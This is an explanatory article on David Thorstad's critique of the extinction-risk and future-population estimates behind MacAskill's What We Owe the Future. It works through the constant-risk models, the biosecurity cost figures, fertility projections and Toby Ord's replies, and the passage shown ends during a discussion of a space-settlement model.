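# David Thorstad's critique of the risk and population estimates behind What We Owe the Future

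## The book's argument and what Thorstad objects to

*What We Owe the Future* (2022) is a book by William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford and a leading figure in effective altruism, the movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. MacAskill argues for longtermism, the view that having a good influence on the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of his case depends on the number of people still to be born, which he takes to be immense. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad argues that longtermists' calculations of this kind are too high, often by many orders of magnitude, because they omit dangers that recur in every century and the way human populations actually grow and shrink. If he is right, protecting humanity from extinction would still be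 good, but it would be worth much less than longtermists suppose and might be a worse use of money than ordinary spending on malaria or poverty.

### Three premises and two routes

MacAskill argues from three premises: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. To support the first, he imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail and argues that if a child will cut herself on the shards, it makes no moral difference whether she does so next week or in a hundred years. He allows that people may give extra weight to their families and to those who have benefited them, and claims only that future people matter significantly. The population figures support the second premise. For the third, he points to deliberate successes, such as the United States Constitution, and to unintended effects, such as carbon dioxide that will stay in the atmosphere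 for hundreds of thousands of years.

MacAskill describes two routes to a better future. The first is to ensure survival by preventing extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, which mainly increases how much future life there is. The second is to improve the values and institutions that last, which raises the quality of that life. His main historical example of the second is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might not have happened without the early abolitionists. His main worry is "lock-in", where a single system of values takes hold and persists for an extremely long time.

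In the review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) objects that the book's premises do not establish its conclusion. The same premises hold for philosophers: they matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives. Yet nobody infers that philosophers are a key moral priority. Plant adds that MacAskill never defines "key priority" or compares longtermism with a rival such as global poverty. It is therefore unclear how much a critic would have to reduce the estimated number of future people to undermine the conclusion. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill declines to defend the stronger view that helping future people trumps every other reason for action.

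### How many people, and in what sense

The smaller of MacAskill's two worked figures supposes that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, one million years, with the population holding at its present size. Eight billion people per century for ten thousand centuries makes 80 trillion, or ten thousand future people for each person now alive. (The sum treats a lifetime as a century.)

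The larger estimate is based on humanity staying on Earth for the roughly five hundred million years that the planet remains habitable. MacAskill rounds the present generation up to ten billion, and ten billion people in each of five million centuries makes 5 × 10^16 lives. He illustrates this with a diagram in which each stick figure stands for ten billion people. Ten figures represent everyone who has ever lived, one represents the present generation, and the rest represent future people. MacAskill cuts the diagram short, remarking that the full version would fill twenty thousand pages. Thorstad calculates from the same assumptions that it would contain five million figures, about 250 to a page.

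MacAskill thinks both numbers could be higher. If all habitable land were as densely populated as the Netherlands, about nine times the current average, some seventy billion people could be alive at once, and settling other star systems would allow for vastly more. He also regards five hundred million years as cautious, citing in the *End Notes* estimates that Earth will support complex life for roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion years. Thorstad's objections concern whether humanity will survive that long and how many children people will have, which estimates of Earth's habitability don't address.

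Whether those objections apply to the book depends on whether 5 × 10^16 is an illustration, a possibility, or an expected value. An expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred people has an expected value of ten lives saved, even though saving exactly ten is not a possible outcome. An expected number of future people would likewise average over every possible future, so short futures would lower it.

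The diagram illustrates a hypothetical scenario, not an expected value. MacAskill introduces the 80 trillion with "suppose" and the stick figures with "just consider the scenario", and attaches no probability to either. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) does estimate the expected size of the future, putting it at no fewer than 100 trillion lives on the assumption that humanity never leaves Earth. This lower bound is one five-hundredth of the number behind MacAskill's diagram.

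But MacAskill goes beyond illustration and uses expected-value reasoning to conclude, without any "suppose", that humanity's life expectancy is enormous. He writes that a 10 percent chance of surviving for five hundred million years gives humanity a life expectancy of over fifty million years, and that a 1 percent chance of lasting until the last ordinary stars form gives over ten billion. He reasons similarly that the population can fall by at most eight billion but could grow almost without limit. At ten billion people per century, fifty million years would come to 5 × 10^15 expected lives, a tenth of what the diagram represents, though MacAskill does not make this calculation himself. He gives no argument for the 10 percent, and nearly everything here depends on it. He is even less guarded on his page for the book, where he writes of "trillions of people to come".

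Showing that the stick-figure scenario is unlikely would not refute it, because MacAskill never said it was likely. But he does assert that the expected number of future people is immense "on any reasonable accounting", and the second premise would lose most of its force if that number were modest.

### Why large numbers make small risks matter

The number of future people matters morally only given some view about the value of people existing. The view most helpful to longtermists is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, so additional happy lives add value. On this view, extinction is bad both because of the deaths it involves and because it prevents every good life that would have followed.

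Many philosophers reject this. On the rival intuition of neutrality, morality favours making people happy but is indifferent to creating happy people. If that is correct, the 5 × 10^16 missing lives are no loss. MacAskill spends a chapter arguing against neutrality. As Plant notes, his own view is strictly speaking a "critical level" view, on which a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. MacAskill sets the threshold low, so in practice his view differs only slightly from the total view.

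On the total view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing the future can be very valuable. If the future would hold 5 × 10^16 lives, the larger of MacAskill's figures, then a project that lowers the probability of losing all of it by one-millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is worth as much, in expectation, as saving 5 × 10^8, or five hundred million, people. MacAskill's passage on population contains no such calculation, but longtermists have made them elsewhere. In a 2021 paper on strong longtermism, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of fourteen cents each. For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell puts the cost of saving a life with bed nets against malaria at around $5,000.

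The multiplication is sound only if averting the danger really does secure the whole of the future on the other side of it.

### The paper and its targets

Thorstad wrote *Three mistakes* at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre where, according to Thorstad's CV, he held a postdoctoral fellowship from July 2020 to August 2023. The institute, which had also issued Greaves and MacAskill's paper and Newberry's report, released Thorstad's as a working paper in July 2023. The journal *Ethics* published the article online on 9 September 2024 and in print that October, under the shorter title *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (Thorstad 2024). A five-part series on Thorstad's blog, Reflective Altruism, covers the same material for a wider audience. It began on 27 May 2023 with *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*.

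Existential risk, in these titles, means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad alleges three mistakes in the way people value reducing it:

- They work with cumulative risk, the probability that extinction happens at least once over a very long stretch of time, when people today can mostly affect only period risk, the probability of extinction within a single period such as the present century.
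- They ignore background risk, the extinction risk that remains whatever a given intervention achieves, and so value the removal of one danger as if no other could later destroy what it saved.
- They neglect population dynamics, the way a population changes through births, deaths and migration, and count instead how many people a region could support, which is its carrying capacity.

Thorstad directs his complaint about cumulative risk at the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2013 article, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes about 10^16 lives, and inferred that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad concedes that this is "not strictly speaking false" but calls it misleading. His example for background risk is a 2017 study by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie,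 who estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by one percent. Thorstad also accuses them of the cumulative risk error, because they count that one percent reduction across all the centuries to come.

Thorstad brings in MacAskill's book when he makes the charge about population dynamics, and he takes only one number from it, the one behind the stick figures. He lists it alongside Bostrom's estimate and three from Greaves and MacAskill, all calculated by multiplying a population per century by a number of centuries. The table below adds MacAskill's mammal-species estimate, which Thorstad leaves out.

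| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, lifespan of a mammal species | 8 × 10^9 | 10^4 | 8 × 10^13 |
| MacAskill, habitable lifetime of Earth | 10^10 | 5 × 10^6 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom, Earth for a billion years | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^16 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, Earth | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, solar system | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 |
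| Greaves and MacAskill, Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 |

Of the book's two worked figures, Thorstad chose the one that is about six hundred times larger. He also changes how he describes it. At first he fairly reports it as a conditional: if humanity survives at ten billion people for five hundred million years, five million stick figures are yet to come. Some pages later, after introducing forecasts of falling fertility, he calls the same number "MacAskill's projection" and then an estimate, although it was neither. The contrast he draws between five million figures and two or three is therefore starker than the book warrants, though it would still be very stark if he had started from 80 trillion.

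Thorstad's charge about background risk applies to the book at only one point, where he recalculates every number he has collected, assuming a constant risk of extinction per century. MacAskill's number shrinks by a factor of thousands or more. Otherwise Thorstad cites the book only in passing, for instance as one of several works that rank engineered diseases among the main threats to humanity. He does not claim that MacAskill confuses cumulative risk with period risk, and anyone making that complaint would have to base it on MacAskill's remarks about life expectancy.

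### What Thorstad grants

The phrase "mistakes in moral mathematics" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who used it for errors in moral reasoning, such as miscounting one person's share in what a group does. The three mistakes Thorstad identifies concern probabilities and population sizes, and he grants his opponents nearly every moral assumption they could want.

Thorstad assumes something close to the total view, and he values actions in a broadly consequentialist way, by how good their outcomes are. He does this partly because these assumptions suit the longtermist best, and partly to keep his argument separate from the many existing ones. Philosophers have resisted longtermism by appealing to neutrality, aversion to risk, special duties towards people now alive, and discounting the well-being of future people. He thinks most of these objections are hard to defend if one accepts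 the longtermist's arithmetic, because they require explaining why one should decline to save future lives at fourteen cents each. If the real price is thousands of times higher, the same objections are much easier to defend.

In his models, Thorstad treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction. He gives three reasons: many of the estimates he examines are also limited to extinction, on many views little of value would follow the other kinds of catastrophe, and including them would complicate the mathematics. This is reasonable for his purposes, but it excludes much of MacAskill's book, such as permanent collapse, the lock-in of bad values and the project of improving the values that last. MacAskill has since come to put more weight on that project. In Forethought's *Better Futures* he gives humanity a better than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, expects a surviving civilisation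 to achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best feasible future, and infers that there is more to gain from improving the future than from making sure humanity survives.

Thorstad mostly sets aside two other matters. One is digital minds, which might far outnumber human beings and whose populations might grow by quite different rules. The other is the Time of Perils hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. It was a main subject of an earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, but *Three mistakes* discusses it only briefly. Thorstad acknowledges that a longtermist who could establish the hypothesis could use it to argue that reducing existential risk remains highly valuable.

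## Extinction risk that recurs every century

The 5 × 10^16 future lives behind MacAskill's diagram will exist only if humanity survives five million centuries. Even a small risk in each century makes that very unlikely, because the risks accumulate. Thorstad's first two objections start from this fact.

### Period risk and cumulative risk

Let r be the period risk, here the chance of extinction in a single century. If r is the same in every century, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)^N, so the cumulative risk is 1 − (1 − r)^N. At a period risk of 1 percent, cumulative risk is 63 percent over a hundred centuries and 99.996 percent over a thousand.

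A reduction in risk can be relative or absolute. A relative reduction removes a fraction of the initial risk, so a 10 percent relative reduction lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. An absolute reduction subtracts percentage points, so a ten-point reduction lowers the same risk to 10 percent. Bostrom's claim that reducing risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth a hundred million lives refers to an absolute reduction of 10^-8 in cumulative risk.

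Thorstad points out that after such a reduction, humanity must have at least a 10^-8 chance of surviving all ten million centuries in Bostrom's scenario. If the risk r is the same in every century, then (1 − r)^10,000,000 must be at least 10^-8, so r can be at most about 1.8 × 10^-6, or one in 540,000. (The working paper gives 1.6 × 10^-6, which would make the chance of survival about eleven times higher.) Many longtermists put existential risk this century at 15 to 20 percent, so the average risk per century would have to be about a hundred thousand times lower than that. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's "small" reduction is enormous, and that it depends mainly on distant generations whom people today can hardly influence.

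But a project today could lower cumulative risk without itself making all those later centuries safe. The chance of surviving ten million centuries is the chance of surviving this one multiplied by the chance, S, of surviving the rest. Lowering this century's risk by x therefore lowers cumulative risk by x × S. If humanity is almost certain to last after this century, S is close to 1, and Bostrom's reduction in cumulative risk requires a reduction of about the same size in this century's risk. If S is tiny, lowering this century's risk alone will have little effect on cumulative risk.

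Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, made a similar reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Thorstad had shared the paper. Ord argued that Bostrom needs some chance that risk will eventually become very low, but that the project he is valuing need not bring this about. Ord suggested that a one-in-a-million chance would be enough, and said that his own best guess was much higher. On Bostrom's conservative population figures, a one-in-a-million chance is not enough, because it reduces the expected benefit from a hundred million lives to a hundred (10^-8 × 10^-6 × 10^16). Ord is right that the project need not itself create lasting safety, but Bostrom's number still depends on lasting safety being likely.

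### How many lives to expect

Thorstad uses a simple model, crediting it to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to estimate how many people will live if the danger never goes away. In the model, each century contains v lives as long as humanity survives, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value follows extinction.

Counting a century only if humanity reaches the end of it, the first century contributes v(1 − r) expected lives, the second v(1 − r)^2, and so on without end. Call the total E. Every term after the first is the previous term multiplied by 1 − r, so E = v(1 − r) + (1 − r)E. Solving for E gives

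E = v(1 − r)/r.

The factor (1 − r)/r is the number of centuries humanity can expect to survive. The table applies the formula to both of the book's worked figures, though Thorstad recalculates only the larger one.

| Risk per century | Expected centuries | Lives, if Earth's habitability sets the limit (originally 5 × 10^16) | Lives, if a mammal species' lifespan sets the limit (originally 8 × 10^13) |
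|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 1% | 99 | 10^12 | 8 × 10^11 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10^13 | 8 × 10^12 |

The number of MacAskill's stick figures falls from five million to four, about a hundred, or about a thousand, depending on the level of risk. The populations in his two scenarios originally differed by a factor of roughly six hundred. They are now almost equal, and differ only because one scenario has ten billion people per century and the other eight. Whether humanity could last one million years or five hundred million no longer matters, because at these levels of risk it would almost certainly die out much sooner.

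### Which risk estimate to use

The 20 percent row is close to Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. But MacAskill estimates in *Better Futures* that we have a more than 80 percent chance of surviving this century, so 20 percent is an upper limit on his estimate of the risk. elifland (2022), who shares MacAskill's concern for future people, even criticizes him in *My take on What We Owe the Future* for underestimating the risk of a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with ours.

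More importantly, every row assumes that the risk stays the same forever, while the book's remarks on life expectancy make sense only if the risk changes. The figure MacAskill uses there, a 10 percent chance of surviving five hundred million years, corresponds to a constant risk of about one in two million per century, roughly two thousand times lower than the risk in even the lowest row. He can combine that figure with a serious risk today only by assuming that the risk will later fall. The table therefore shows how much his numbers depend on that assumption, but not what he should believe about the length of the future.

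Thorstad doesn't accept the 20 percent row either, but he uses it because so many longtermists do. Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert, who interviewed him for their podcast Bio(un)ethical, recalled him saying elsewhere that, if pressed, he would give a figure a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's. In the episode, *#18 David Thorstad*, he defends low estimates by pointing out that species like ours are hard to kill. Researchers have examined asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and in his view have found human extinction unlikely in each case. Longtermists have responded by attributing most of the risk to future pathogens and AI, about which there is much less evidence. Thorstad calls this "regression to the inscrutable". He agrees that if the risk is high, it must come from sources like these, but he thinks that ruling out the better-understood dangers should have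 lowered the total risk estimate.

Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, makes the same complaint about biological risk. He reports that many leading effective altruists put the chance of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1 and 3.3 percent. The highest figure is Ord's estimate of one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Thorstad finds that Ord's arguments consist mostly of familiar facts about laboratory leaks and weapons programmes, which he thinks fall far short of supporting so high a number. He adds that disease is confirmed to have wiped out only one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. One commenter replied that current evidence is little help in predicting what amateurs will be able to do with the biology of 2085. That seems a fair objection to confidence that the risk is tiny, but it doesn't support an estimate of one in thirty.

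Thorstad's two criticisms also work against each other. If he persuades longtermists that the risk is one in six hundred per century instead of 20 percent, and they keep the constant-risk model, the expected number of future lives rises from 4 × 10^10 to 6 × 10^12.

### What a project is worth

Suppose a project removes one-hundredth of this century's risk, lowering it from 20 percent to 19.8 percent. The simple method multiplies the absolute cut, 0.002, by 5 × 10^16 lives to get 10^14 lives.

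Under the constant-risk model, if humanity survives this century, it gets the century's v lives plus an expected v(1 − r)/r in later centuries, for a total of v/r. With ten billion lives per century and r at 20 percent, v/r is 5 × 10^10. Multiplying by 0.002 gives 10^8 lives, one-millionth of the first answer.

More generally, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r, and survival is worth v/r, so the cut is worth fv regardless of r. When risk is higher, the same proportional cut raises the chance of survival more, but the future it protects is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly. Even a project that removed all of this century's risk would add only v, one century's worth of lives.

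Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* tests this result under more generous assumptions. If the 1 percent cut applied to this and every later century, it would be worth about 5 × 10^8 lives at 20 percent risk. It would be worth the same if it affected only this century but the value of later centuries grew linearly, with the tenth worth ten times the first. If value grew with the square of the number of centuries, the cut would be worth 4.5 × 10^9 lives. All of these values are far smaller than 10^14.

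These benefits are still not tiny compared with those of other ways of doing good. At GiveWell's $5,000 per life, saving 10^8 people with bed nets would cost $500 billion, so on this rough comparison the project would be the better buy if it were cheaper than that. About sixteen million of the lives saved would be those of people already alive, since 0.2 percent of eight billion is sixteen million. Ord similarly says that if risk stays high, the benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to merely "large". The constant-risk model rules out astronomical value, but judging a project still requires knowing what it costs and how much risk it removes.

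### Improving values instead

MacAskill's other route to a better future, improving the values and institutions that last, also depends on how long humanity survives. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that if extinction risk is high, nearly everything aimed at the long term loses value, including "passing on good values to humanity". He doesn't calculate this loss for the book, so the calculation below extends his point.

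A reform that made every future life 1 percent better, for as long as there are people, would be worth as much as 5 × 10^14 additional lives if there were 5 × 10^16 future lives. With a constant extinction risk of r per century, it would be worth 1 percent of v(1 − r)/r, which is 4 × 10^8 lives at a risk of 20 percent, about 10^10 at 1 percent and about 10^11 at 0.1 percent. It would be worth less if later generations might undo it.

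Here r doesn't cancel, so a higher r reduces the value of better values but doesn't change the value of a relative cut in this century's risk. Even so, the reform is worth more than a 1 percent relative cut at each of these risk levels, with four times the value at 20 percent risk and about a hundred times the value at 1 percent. This fits MacAskill's later preference for this kind of work, though the comparison doesn't account for which of the two is easier to achieve.

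### The biosecurity example

The 1 percent cut in biological risk that Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced at $250 billion is relative to the existing risk. They assumed a population of ten billion for a million years, or 10^16 life-years, and divided the cost by the life-years saved, using three estimates of how often a biological catastrophe would occur.

Thorstad objects that this treats disease as the only thing that could end those million years. He divides the total risk r into biological risk, b, and background risk, which the spending doesn't change. A permanent 1 percent cut in b adds 10^12 × 0.01b/(r(r − 0.01b)) life-years. If the cut affects only this century, which he thinks is more realistic, it adds 10^12 × 0.01b/r. The table gives the cost per life-year, calculated from these formulas because a few of the working paper's entries don't match them.

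| Biological risk per century | Original method | Total risk 1%, permanent cut | Total risk 1%, this century only | Total risk 20%, permanent cut | Total risk 20%, this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $0.25 to $0.50 | $25 to $50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $18 to $50 | $1,800 to $5,000 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |
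| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $31 to $1,600 | $3,100 to $160,000 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |

(In the first row, the columns for a 1 percent total risk stop at a biological risk of 1 percent, since the part can't exceed the whole.)

At a total risk of 1 percent, allowing for background risk changes almost nothing. The original method multiplies the yearly benefit by 10,000 centuries, and the corrected formula multiplies it by roughly 1/r², where r is the total risk, which at 1 percent is also 10,000. Limiting the reduction in risk to this century raises the cost a hundredfold. At 20 percent, 1/r² is only 25, so background risk alone raises the cost by a factor of 400, and the limit to one century raises it by a further factor of five.

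Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health programmes. If the cut lasts one century, the cost meets that benchmark only with the highest estimates of biological risk and a total risk of 1 percent. But the formula for a one-century cut simplifies to $25 × r/b, so the cost depends on the share of total extinction risk that is biological. Thorstad takes his high total from pessimists such as Ord and his biological risks from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, most of whose estimates are far below Ord's. Using Ord's figures for both, one in six overall and one in thirty for engineered pandemics, gives $125 per life-year, only slightly worse than the benchmark.

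### Why pessimism can weaken the case

In the constant-risk model, a given relative cut in extinction risk is worth the same at any level of risk, and an absolute cut is worth fv/r, which falls as r rises. This contradicts the usual assumption that reducing the risk matters more when the risk is higher. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off this century's risk adds 10^9 lives if r is 1 percent but only 5 × 10^7 if r is 20 percent.

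Thorstad compared this to deciding about cancer treatment when he talked to Pierson and Gibert. At 34, he would accept a gruelling treatment with a fifty-fifty chance of success, because he would have a long life ahead of him. At 95, he might prefer a comfortable couple of years in a hospice. A civilisation that faces a 15 or 20 percent risk of extinction every century is more like the older patient, and has more reason to look after the people it already has.

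The comparison works only if the danger continues. Let p be the risk this century and r the risk in every century after it. A relative cut f in p is then worth f × p × v/r. Pessimism about this century raises this value, and pessimism about later centuries lowers it. In the original model the two effects cancel because p and r are equal. With p at 20 percent and r at 0.1 percent, the 1 percent cut is worth 2 × 10^10 lives, two hundred times as much as before. So the argument of longtermists who warn of grave danger now also depends on that danger passing. Thorstad also mentions that a high risk may be easier to reduce than a low one, in which case a pessimist might get a larger cut for the same money.

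Ord broadly accepts the point about pessimism but says he already made it in *The Precipice*, where he says that people who think the risk is low typically treat this as a reason not to prioritise it. He was surprised that Thorstad cited the book for the view that risk will fall but not for this point.

### Mistakes or disputed assumptions

Ord also doubted that the first two mistakes Thorstad describes are different, since both come down to whether risk stays high. He is right about Bostrom's scenario, where everything depends on S, the chance of surviving the later centuries. In the biosecurity example, the two can be separated because one correction allows for other dangers and the other limits how long the spending works. At a total risk of 1 percent, allowing for other dangers has almost no effect, while limiting how long the spending works has a very large one.

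Ord objected mainly to the word "mistake", and found the title misleading and slightly insulting to the people the paper criticises. Parfit had criticised faulty moral reasoning, whereas Thorstad disputes assumptions about how risk and population will change. Ord thought it reasonable for Millett and Snyder-Beattie to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species, and said that permanently high risk would be the more contentious assumption. Another reader asked Ord why, calling this "really the heart of the disagreement".

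Ord's case is stronger on most of these points. Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's claim isn't strictly false, and a constant risk of 20 percent needs as much defending as a falling one. The clearest candidate for an actual mistake is one that Thorstad points out in a footnote. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate the risk of catastrophe and the number of future life-years separately and then multiply them, although a future with more risk will on average contain fewer people. Ord called this point more intriguing than the main objection and wished Thorstad had developed it. MacAskill's remarks on life expectancy don't contain this error.

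## How many people the future is likely to hold

Thorstad's third objection is that longtermists neglect population dynamics. It would apply even if humanity faced no danger of extinction, because the population could still shrink. MacAskill's stick figures require ten billion people in every century for five hundred million years.

### Capacity and fertility

Thorstad argues that longtermists confuse carrying capacity with likely population. This criticism applies to Greaves and MacAskill's figures for the solar system and the Milky Way, but less well to *What We Owe the Future*, where MacAskill's figure of ten billion people is far below the number he thinks Earth could hold. His assumption that the population stays at that level is questionable.

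For most of history, carrying capacity was a fair guide to population. Under what Thorstad calls the Malthusian regime, people wanted more children than they could feed. Whenever the economy grew, so did the population, until average incomes fell back to near subsistence. Industrialisation ended this regime. The world could now support far more than eight billion people at well above subsistence, but people have chosen smaller families. Thorstad attributes this choice to women's empowerment and paid work, declining religiosity and changing ideas about family life. The global average fell from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 by the time he wrote.

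A population replaces itself only if each woman has, on average, one daughter who survives to adulthood. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls, so this takes about 2.05 births per woman, plus a little more to make up for early deaths. At 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020, 100 women have 166 children, of whom about 81 are girls. Those 81 have 66 daughters, who have 53 daughters, and the tenth generation, about three hundred years later, has only 12 women.

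If each generation is 81 percent as large as the last, the total number of future people is finite even if the decline never stops. At 135 million births a year, a thirty-year generation is about four billion people, and all later generations together would total 4 × 0.81/0.19, or 17 billion. This is the same formula as for constant risk, with the 19 percent shrinkage per generation replacing the risk per century.

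### The projection

In *With a Whimper* (2023), the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears replace this rough sum with a cohort-component model, which follows the people born in each period as they age, have children and die. They use the United Nations' central projection up to 2100, then assume that fertility in every country moves gradually to a single long-run level. That level is 1.66 children per woman in their main scenario and between 1.0 and 1.8 in the variants. Spears, Vyas and colleagues describe the method in more detail in *Long-term population projections* (2024). Each country's fertility rate changes by 3 percent every five years until it reaches the long-run level, and life expectancy rises to 100 years.

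At a fertility rate of 1.66, about 26 billion more people would be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. The birth figures in the table are calculated from the percentages that Geruso and Spears give for each variant.

| Long-run births per woman | Example from 2023 | Future births | Year when annual births fall below 10 million |
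|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 36 billion | 2660 |
| 1.66 | United States | 26 billion | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 21 billion | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 20 billion | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 20 billion | 2270 |

Thorstad concludes that MacAskill's five million stick figures become two or three. (At a fertility rate of 1.8, the percentages imply nearly four, but Geruso and Spears also count three.) If 26 billion were the right number, the project that lowers this century's extinction risk from 20 to 19.8 percent would save, in expectation, 52 million future lives and 16 million people already alive. People living today would account for almost a quarter of its value.

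Geruso and Spears are more careful than Thorstad about comparing their work with MacAskill's. They say MacAskill answers a different question, because he describes what could happen if humanity overcame every obstacle to sustaining ten billion people, whereas they describe what would happen if fertility stayed low. They do not offer a fertility rate of 1.66 as a prediction, and they admit there is "something silly about following the projection down forever".

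The number of future people depends almost entirely on whether the decline lasts forever. Spears and colleagues also modelled a return to replacement fertility. If it began in 2125, the population would settle at about eight billion, and if it began fifty years later, at two to four billion. Even two billion people, each living for a century, would add up to 10^16 lives over MacAskill's five million centuries, which is a fifth of his number. If the decline never stopped, only two or three of his five million stick figures would remain.

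The evidence that low fertility persists is strong but limited. Geruso and Spears found 27 countries with good records where women born since 1950 have averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lifetimes, and the average has not since risen above two in any of them. They also cite a statistical forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90 percent chance of global fertility below replacement in 2300. But the records cover a few decades and the forecast less than three centuries, so neither is much evidence about the next million years.

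### Newer forecasts

The final version of Geruso and Spears's chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. In an overview of the chapter, *Depopulation and longtermism* (2025), Geruso keeps the estimate of fewer than thirty billion future lives but calls depopulation "a risk, not a certainty". He also leaves open whether the population would stabilise after falling to a few hundred million. He worries that a population that small might not survive a disaster that a larger one could. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Geruso and Spears conclude that persistent low fertility is "a likely future".

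The United Nations' latest projections, from 2024, show the world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The Austrian newspaper Kurier, in *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), was still reporting that forecast in July 2026. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a peak of nine billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), in *新研究* (2026). They suggest that global fertility may fall below replacement in 2026, for the first time in history.

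Thorstad's argument is about what happens after the population peak that both forecasts describe. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria has extended its scenarios to 2300. Its *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) projects 4.2 billion people in 2300 in the central scenario, where fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman. Across all four scenarios, the population that year ranges from about one billion to more than fifteen billion. The institute assigns the scenarios no probabilities, but the highest figure is well above the ten billion that MacAskill assumes.

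### What the book says about falling fertility

MacAskill does discuss the risk of depopulation later in the book, in connection with economic stagnation and the lock-in of values, as Geruso and Spears note. Depopulation could lead to stagnation because new technology comes from people, and a shrinking population is likely to produce fewer new ideas. Thorstad does not mention these passages, and it would be unfair to say that the whole book neglects the risk.

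The criticism is fairer when applied to the headline figure. The diagram leaves out the possibility of decline, and MacAskill does not revise it after explaining why the population might fall. A reader who remembers only the stick figures will not know that he takes depopulation seriously. In his defence, he offered the diagram only as a scenario, but he never says how likely growth or decline is.

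### Could fertility recover?

One reason to expect a recovery is that groups with many children may come to make up most of the population. Suppose a group of a million people keeps having three children per woman, and every child stays in the group. It grows by 46 percent per generation and reaches eight billion in about 24 generations, or seven hundred years. But if a third of the children leave in each generation, the group slowly shrinks.

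Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't adopt their parents' norms. High-fertility groups would also need many centuries to dominate the population, and their norms could change in that time. Geruso and Spears report that where average fertility is below three, differences between groups raise it by only about 4 percent, which would lift an average of 1.66 to 1.73. These are good reasons not to expect high-fertility groups to reverse population decline in the next few centuries. They are much weaker on MacAskill's timescale, because five hundred million years contain some seven hundred thousand periods of seven centuries, and a single group whose fertility stayed high and whose children stayed in the group might be enough.

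Technology might also raise birth rates by making it easier to bring up children. Thorstad replies that birth rates fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment, economic growth and a near-halving of working hours in many countries made it easier. Geruso and Spears allow that artificial wombs and robotic nannies could one day make a difference, but they doubt that anyone should be confident of getting them within three hundred years, by which time there may be far fewer scientists and engineers to develop them.

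Thorstad falls back on the argument that even a recovery would leave the population far below carrying capacity. This is a strong objection to estimates of 10^36 lives across the Milky Way, which assume that people fill the galaxy, but it does little to weaken the book's figure, which assumes only that each generation replaces itself.

In his comments on Thorstad's forum post, Ord conceded that carrying capacity is probably a poor proxy for population in many situations, but thought it better than extending current trends for millions of years. He agreed that longtermists should add permanent population collapse to the cases they consider, and predicted that this "won't change the EV [expected value] much". The arithmetic supports this unless collapse is nearly certain, since even a 90 percent chance of permanent collapse would cut the expected number of lives only about tenfold.

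### Settling the stars

Thorstad adapts a model of space settlement from Tarsney (2020), *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, to show that population dynamics matter even on very optimistic assumptions. Christian Tarsney, a philosopher then at the Global Priorities Institute, compares two ways to spend a million dollars. In Thorstad's version, one yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health), which is comparable to good global health programmes. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. If humanity survives, settlers spread from Earth in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach adds 5 percent of the value of life on Earth today. This continues until humanity dies out, which has the same probability of happening every year. The long-term project is better if the extinction risk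 is below about 1.34 percent per century.

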